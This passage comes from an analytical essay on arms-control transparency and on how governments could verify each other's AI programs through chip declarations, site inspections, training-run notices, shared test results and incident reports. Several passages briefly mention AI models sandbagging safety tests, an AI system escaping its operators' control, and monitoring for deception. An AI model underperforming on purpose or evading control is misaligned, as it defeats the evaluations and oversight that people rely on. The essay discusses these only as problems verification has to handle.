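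Better sensors can make inspections unnecessary, as satellites did for some Cold War limits, but they will not necessarily help. Vaynman (2021) points out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that information used to check an agreement can also give a military advantage. A neutral inspector could in principle report only whether a state was complying, but after the CIA used the inspection teams in Iraq, a government might reasonably doubt that the inspector would stay neutral.

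Monitoring has often been weak. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University in Sweden, examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 percent of the weapons they regulated had no oversight. In a second analysis by the centre (2026), oversight increased only partly with the danger of the weapon. This may be because the most dangerous weapons tend to involve the most sensitive secrets, though governments may also find strict verification expensive or unwelcome.

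The theory is about which agreements governments sign, but it also affects how to interpret the record of what planners did afterward. States disclosed what they could safely reveal, so the disclosures that would have done most to change a planner's mind may be among those no government ever agreed to make.

### When more information makes things worse

Coe and Vaynman assume that more monitoring gives a more accurate picture. In their basic model, inspectors can miss cheating but never accuse an honest state. They acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state could comply and still be punished.

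False alarms also make a clean inspection less reassuring. Suppose that inspectors see something suspicious on 60 percent of visits to a state that is cheating, but also on 30 percent of visits to an honest one. Starting from even odds, a clean visit lowers the probability of cheating to only 36 percent, compared with 29 percent if there were no false alarms. A suspicious visit raises it to 67 percent, and nearly a third of honest states will have to explain themselves.

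Political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied what happens when governments have plenty of ambiguous information. The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information* summarizes their 1999 article on seven crises between the War of 1812 and the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Neither side wanted war in any of them, but four ended in war. Finel and Lord concluded that transparency often made the crisis worse. They could not tell what effect it had in the First World War, and in one case they thought a lack of transparency had helped ease tensions.

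In 1967, the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israel's lively press and politics. Newspapers emphasized Israeli leaders' belligerent statements but also reported disagreement among Israelis over how to respond to him. He concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain. He had so much material that he could find support for whatever he already believed. In 1898, when Britain and France disputed territory on the upper Nile, newspapers in both countries emphasized threats and played down conciliatory remarks. Officials kept up secret talks, and France backed down.

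Finel and Lord deliberately chose crises that neither side wanted to turn into wars, where better information should have helped most. But a study of crises cannot include any that openness prevented. They also define "transparency" very broadly, to include information about a government's preferences, intentions and capabilities, according to Comor's (2002) review of their edited book, *Power and Conflict in the Age of Transparency*. Nasser, for example, was interpreting newspapers rather than an agreed list of Israeli tanks. A declared total for a missile base leaves less room for wishful reading than a politician's speech does.

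Noise can still be a problem. Russia issued thousands of exercise notices, but NATO learned little from them about the few exercises that mattered. An accurate declaration may also be frightening. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Limits of Transparency* quotes Lord's warning, from a later book, that information about military capabilities "may show vulnerability and encourage aggression by the strong against the weak". The British Admiralty had a similar worry. Lord adds that some disputes come from real conflicts of interest, which disclosure cannot resolve.

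Despite these arguments, Lord thinks openness is good for international politics on balance and may prevent some conflicts. She objects to the belief that openness is an easy route to peace.

### Did openness cause the change or follow it?

Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, credits confidence-building with an essential role in improving East–West relations, though he ranks it behind formal arms control. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* similarly claims that the New START, INF, CFE and Open Skies treaties stabilized the competition between East and West. But all of these treaties except Open Skies also limited or banned weapons, so their success would not show that the disclosures mattered.

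Fisher (1998), in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, found that nobody had clearly established that confidence-building measures helped to transform East–West relations. Political events seemed to come before the measures. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both. The Helsinki rules followed both NATO's 1967 decision to pursue détente alongside defence and West Germany's treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland. The Vienna agreement of 1990 followed Gorbachev's opening to the West.

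The Stockholm agreement of 1986 fits this sequence less well. Its negotiators began work when relations were bad. The talks on intermediate-range and strategic missiles had collapsed in late 1983, leaving Stockholm as the only East–West arms control forum still operating. Fisher credits much of the result to persistent European diplomats and American leadership. So governments can negotiate such rules before they trust each other, although the Soviet Union accepted inspections only after Gorbachev came to power.

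In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, Marie-France Desjardins doubts that such rules are an easy first step. She argues that enthusiasts have oversold them and understated the obstacles, and that they take as much painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing disputes between states. This would help explain why the more ambitious rules came after relations had begun to improve. According to Fisher, Desjardins also worries that governments have begun to value the process of cooperation more than military security, possibly at its expense.

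Hughes (2024), in *Is security still the chiefest enemy?*, finds little sign that the European measures convinced governments of one another's benign intentions. He blames competitive negotiations that left the transparency incomplete, rules that could not adapt to new technology, and a shift in attention from rivals' intentions to their capabilities. That shift was not necessarily a failure for planners. In 1989 the DIA still distrusted Gorbachev but accepted a longer warning time because the Soviets were withdrawing tanks.

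That change came before the CFE countries exchanged any data, which supports Fisher and Desjardins. But Fisher also raises a third possibility, that openness strengthened a change already under way. The CFE exchange fits this possibility best, because it helped American analysts catch up with a Soviet withdrawal that it had not caused.

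## What AI programs would have to disclose

American analysts could check the Soviet figures of 1990 against years of their own photographs of the same tanks and depots. A planner checking a rival's AI figures could use satellites to find its data centres, which house thousands of AI chips, and could estimate their electricity use, but satellites cannot show what the chips are computing.

A few researchers have tried to work out how governments could show each other that too. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind AI model, began this work by proposing compute monitoring as a way to verify rules on large training runs. Two larger studies followed in July 2025. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues looked for ways to verify rules on any activity that uses thousands of AI chips for months. In *Verification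 for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues asked which kinds of AI agreement governments could verify at all. Both studies focus on chips because they are physical objects used for little else, whereas algorithms fit on a disk and electricity has many other uses.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did no other substantial work, and that there are no large hidden clusters of chips. A cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to beat, so if inspectors would catch a violation 90 percent of the time on three checks but only 20 percent on the fourth, the whole system has about a 20 percent chance of catching him.

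Both studies are about whether a state is obeying an agreement. A defence planner instead needs to know what the rival's AI could do in a war and how soon. Some disclosures would be much more useful for this than others.

### Declared chips and data centres

The simplest disclosure would be a list of large data centres and the chips in them, much like the INF Treaty's list of missile bases. Baker and colleagues would apply it to clusters with the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, though they say a threshold of hundreds of thousands may be practical. A planner could use the list to work out the largest model a rival could train in a given time. The list would also reveal targets for an attack, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they gave each other the coordinates of their missile bases.

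Governments could draw up the list without new technology. Inspectors could check it by tracing random samples of chips from the factory to the scrapheap. By the same arithmetic as for missile sites, if 1 percent of the chips had gone missing, inspectors who tried to trace a random sample of 300 would find at least one missing 95 percent of the time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video tours of data centres, directed remotely by an auditor, as relatively established, and audits of how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to customers as novel. The paper recommends trying out such methods on export controls so that they are ready if governments ever want a broader agreement.

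Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, shipped nearly 4 million data centre processors in 2023 alone. Inspectors who accounted for 95 percent of a stock that size would still be missing nearly 200,000 chips, which would be the equivalent of the spare SS-20s and enough for a very large secret cluster.

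A government could also use chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A declaration that covered only Chinese territory could be accurate and still leave out the chips overseas, as the Soviet list left out the SS-23s in Eastern Europe.

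A government could also build data centres in secret. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train a large model across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, which would make each site easier to hide. Some people have suggested that a state might put its data centres underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether this could work at the scale a leading model requires. Baker and colleagues point out that the state might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building underwater data centres, and that someone there might reveal the project.

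### Inspecting the sites

Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips and check that the building has no undeclared rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does similar checks on the design of nuclear plants, including during construction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", although inspections take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits.

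Inspectors could use physical limits, as they did at Sary Shagan. Suppose that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. A site with a 140-megawatt supply could then run at most 100,000 chips. An inspector who knew the type of chip could therefore calculate the site's maximum computing power without reading any of its data, and a planner could use that figure instead of guessing.

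But the inspector would learn almost nothing about what the chips were for. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's methods as a possible model for AI. The agency's inspections are meant to ensure that nobody diverts nuclear technology to military purposes. Diverting uranium usually means moving or processing it in ways that inspectors can measure, whereas a government could divert an AI chip by loading a different program, without touching the hardware.

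### Checking what the chips computed

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors randomly pick a stretch of training between two copies, rerun it on a computer they trust, and check whether the result roughly matches the later copy. A developer might be able to fake the record of a run that never took place, so the inspectors would need further tests. Even an accurate record would not show whether the developer had also used the chips for something else.

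Inspectors could attach power meters to check whether a cluster did only its declared work. If the chips drew more power than that work needed, or took suspiciously long to finish it, they may have been doing undeclared work. Other devices could record a random sample of the data passing between chips, though the best version would need manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler method, which is to record all traffic between the cluster and the outside world. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how a known cluster was used, but it would not help them find an undeclared one.

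The chips could also keep the records. Some already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. With further work, a chip could produce a signed certificate of which code and data went into a model. These certificates would give inspectors the most detailed evidence, but inspectors would have to trust chips in the hands of the country they were inspecting. Such security features have a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a widely certified one made by Intel. If inspectors found a flaw that software could not fix, replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

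Harack and colleagues would combine these methods with a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard together. The inspected country would first hand over short codes computed from its data. The codes reveal nothing about the data but would expose any later change. The country would then load the data into the centre, where a program would check them against the codes and the rules and release only the verdict. This would let a country prove that its data meet the rules while keeping the data secret, whereas the codes at Votkinsk accompanied data that anyone could read.

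The table gives Harack and colleagues' judgement of what governments could verify.

| Agreement | If governments started today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
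| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They think engineers might design, build and deploy the external devices in as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues, however, expect cheats to be able to get around both the chip-based methods and the external devices until there is substantial progress. Their working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, also warns that precise checks may require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. The two views are compatible if engineers can produce a working device in months but need years to equip a whole country.

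Even if this system worked perfectly, it might give military planners little information about a rival's strength. Its designers want it to release as little information as possible, ideally just "pass" or "fail". A pass would show that the rival obeyed a rule, but it would help planners estimate the rival's strength only if the rule capped that strength. In 1990, a one-word verdict would have given the CIA no figures to compare with its own.

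### Notice of training runs

A government could announce a large training run in advance, as the Stockholm rules required for military exercises. The notice might give the dates, the site, the number of chips and the planned number of operations. Governments face no technical obstacle to doing this now. Planners would get months of warning that a stronger model might be coming, and an unannounced run would stand out if they could detect it.

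Russia's exercises suggest that a government might evade the rule by splitting one run into several smaller ones, each below the threshold and in a different data centre. Harack and colleagues therefore want inspectors to be able to tell whether work at different sites and times belongs to the same model. Baker and colleagues suggest setting some thresholds at half the level that matters, so that two small violations do not add up to a large one. But a low threshold would also produce more notices of harmless work.

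A notice also doesn't cover what happens after the run. A developer can adapt a finished model for a particular purpose, such as planning air strikes, with a small fraction of the original compute.

### Shared test results

A planner would learn the most from test results, because they measure what a model can do. Inspectors could use confidential computing to test a model without taking a copy of it or showing the developer the questions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has piloted early versions of this with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current technology.

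A developer could also train a model to do well on known safety tests, or the model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. An INF inspector could get a clear answer by measuring a missile stage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent. Methods for reading a model's inner workings are too immature to provide evidence that all experts would accept.

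Reliable tests might not reassure anyone. If they showed that a rival's model was excellent at breaking into military networks, a planner would rightly plan for a worse threat than before. The visits to the Soviet biological laboratories had that effect. A government that expected such a result would have little reason to share it, and others could take its silence as an admission. States might be more willing to share tests of safeguards, such as whether a model refuses to help make a biological weapon, but these would be little help in judging the military balance.

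### Incident reports

If an AI system escaped its operators' control or damaged a foreign network, their government could warn the other side that nobody had ordered an attack. This requires only a staffed contact point. The warning could matter a great deal in a crisis, when a planner might otherwise assume the worst about a sudden failure of his own systems.

Governments can evade the duty by saying nothing, since no inspector can confirm that an incident did not occur. They could also report a real attack as an accident. Baker and colleagues suggest that prompt reporting could help show whether a government was complicit in a company's violation, because the government would probably learn of the violation before foreigners did. But incident reports, like exercise notices, deal with how to interpret an event, so even honest ones would barely change a planner's estimate of the rival's AI.

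### Evaluators inside laboratories

Outside evaluators based in an AI laboratory could talk to staff, follow projects over months and notice when the work no longer matched the laboratory's declarations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale for AI audits. The top level, which the scale's creators do not yet consider feasible, includes short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring for deception.

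Interviews and whistleblower programs are much closer to ready. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of what their employer has declared and having them meet inspectors regularly in person. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, 85 of them "core". Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knew of a violation had an independent 1 percent chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one would reveal it is 94 percent if 287 people know, 57 percent if 85 know, and 18 percent if 20 know. A government could therefore evade this check by using a small, carefully vetted team, and that team could get even smaller as AI systems do more of the research.

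A foreign defence ministry would also have to trust the evaluators. It might doubt the independence of evaluators from the laboratory's own country, while the laboratory would suspect evaluators from the ministry's country of spying. That suspicion would be reasonable, because the CIA used the inspection teams in Iraq to spy. Evaluators at a company also might not see what the armed forces did with a copy of its model.

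### What an exact count leaves open

Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips, each of which can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. It trains a model for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and the chips work at 40 percent of their maximum rate. The total is

*100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations*

Small errors in the declaration hardly matter. If inspectors knew the number of chips to within 5 percent and the rate only to between 35 and 45 percent, the total would still be between 2.6 × 10²⁶ and 3.7 × 10²⁶.

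The capability of the resulting model is far less certain, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Their data ended in 2023, so the current rate may differ. The table uses their range to show how many of the same chips the country in the example would need to train an equally capable model in 90 days.

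| Time since the original run | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 year | 55,000 | 35,000 | 19,000 |
| 2 years | 30,000 | 12,500 | 3,600 |
| 3 years | 17,000 | 4,400 | 700 |

After three years the estimates differ by a factor of about 25. A planner who assumes the worst would use the right-hand column, where 700 hidden chips could do what once took 100,000. Newer chips would reduce the number further. A declaration of hardware cannot rule out this worst case, because a rival could keep its best algorithms secret.

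The same trend makes small gaps in monitoring more serious. If power meters could not detect undeclared work below a tenth of the total, the country in the example could hide a run of about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. On the middle estimate, a run of that size would be enough to match the original model after about 27 months. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see it more as a way to watch the most advanced systems while others prepare defences.

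Models can also be copied. When the Soviets crushed an SS-20, they had one fewer missile, but deleting a model does not eliminate it if somebody has kept a copy. Harack and colleagues note that training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Once a developer has publicly released such a model, others can modify it and run it on a small scale for thousands of dollars.

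The number of chips still limits how many copies can run at once. If each copy needed eight chips, the 100,000 chips in the example could run 12,500 copies. Knowing this limit would help a planner who feared a huge number of simultaneous cyberattacks, but not one who feared a single copy advising an enemy headquarters, since that copy would need only eight chips.

### Why AI is harder to show than missiles

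The same data centre can serve students, drug companies and an air force, whereas a missile base has no civilian purpose. Harack and colleagues describe the most powerful consumer graphics chips as nearly as capable as AI chips, so even the distinction between AI chips and ordinary ones is blurred. A planner who assumes the worst could count every chip in the country as a military asset, and he would be partly right, because a government might well take over civilian data centres in a war.

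Private ownership also makes disclosure harder. Soviet officers could open a garage roof because the state owned the garage. But companies have built most of the leading AI systems, and their governments would have to compel or pay them to admit inspectors. The companies also hold their customers' data and fear competitors as well as foreign spies. If a company broke the rules, other countries might struggle to tell whether its government had known.

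AI inspections would also put more valuable secrets at risk than missile inspections did. An inspector could not build a missile from the measurements of its canister, but one who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would have the model itself. This makes the trade-off between transparency and security unusually harsh. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors could visit the facilities without seeing the equipment. For armed forces, they propose research on data centres in shipping containers, which the owner could move to secret locations while inspectors kept monitoring them remotely.

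Inspecting large data centres would not reveal some of what planners fear most. A drone can recognize a tank with a small model that runs on board, and training that model may take only modest computing power. Baker and colleagues address large-scale computing and concede that small models may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Inspectors could examine the weapon instead, but its software is secret, and its owner could replace the software after they left. This is largely why Harack and colleagues are so pessimistic about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons.

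### Confidence-building proposals for military AI

Because limits on military AI would be hard to verify, some experts have proposed confidence-building measures instead. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, contains the best-known set. It suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vehicles and aircraft, modelled on a Cold War agreement about naval encounters. It also suggests marking autonomous systems so that others can recognize them, keeping such systems out of certain areas, sharing standards for testing, and keeping humans in control of nuclear launches.

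Most of these measures would make behaviour more predictable without revealing how good anyone's AI is. If markings showed that an approaching boat had no crew, a naval planner might be less likely to misread its movements, but would still not know how many such boats the rival had.

A promise to keep humans in control is harder to check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) mentions that nations might agree to keep AI out of nuclear systems, and that licences built into the hardware might detect unauthorized uses. But no nuclear power seems likely to let a rival install anything in its command system. Inspectors also could not tell whether an officer had evaluated a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

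### What exists between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House used "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

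Public evidence suggests officials were still setting up the channel in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He did not say that either side would share its test results, declare its chips or admit inspectors.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's official news agency quoted Xi as saying only that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will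 Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing.

Nothing public suggests that any of this has reached defence planners. The Treasury secretary has been its main American spokesman, and the first dialogue took place within trade talks. The two armed forces have their own channel under an agreement on safety at sea. They met in Shanghai in 2026, but the Chinese navy's statement, as reported in Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), mentions security at sea and in the air but not AI.

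The incident channel could still help a military commander if the warning arrived in time. But neither government has yet given the other's planners a number they could use in an estimate. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that experts still lacked concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Without such scenarios, it is hard to say which facts the planners would need.

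### The case against disclosure

Some sceptics think AI disclosure cannot work. To prove it has no secret program, a state must account for everything, because a single gap could hide one. The gaps are wide at present, and the table of chip numbers suggests that algorithmic progress will widen them. Inspections could then be worse than none if planners trusted them too much and relaxed while a rival secretly trained models. But a government could treat declarations as one source among several and keep using spies and satellites to check the specific claims in them.

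Others worry that disclosure could be exploited. A network device meant to record traffic could also contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Hardware that refuses to run forbidden programs could let one country disable another's data centres. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could also hinder innovation and concentrate power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that research on verification might guide evaders. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, replies that new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The best of those tools do not yet exist on the necessary scale, so for now the sceptics are more convincing about checks on what chips compute. Their case against a simple list of data centres is much weaker, because anyone can already find many of them in satellite pictures.

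A third objection is that the leading country does not need an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes that international cooperation might be unnecessary if the United States could keep its lead through export controls and very strong cybersecurity. Bessent has argued that American laboratories must stay ahead because this is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But Chinese planners would still not know what the United States intended to do with its lead. American planners would still have to guess how far behind China was, since Bessent said only that it was "probably many years behind" in chips.

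Political conditions for disclosure are poor. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, and Harack and colleagues accept that most AI computing will remain unverifiable unless governments decide otherwise. However, declaring chips or announcing a training run would not limit AI programs. The Soviet Union and NATO agreed to announce and inspect military exercises in 1986, four years before they agreed to limit tanks.
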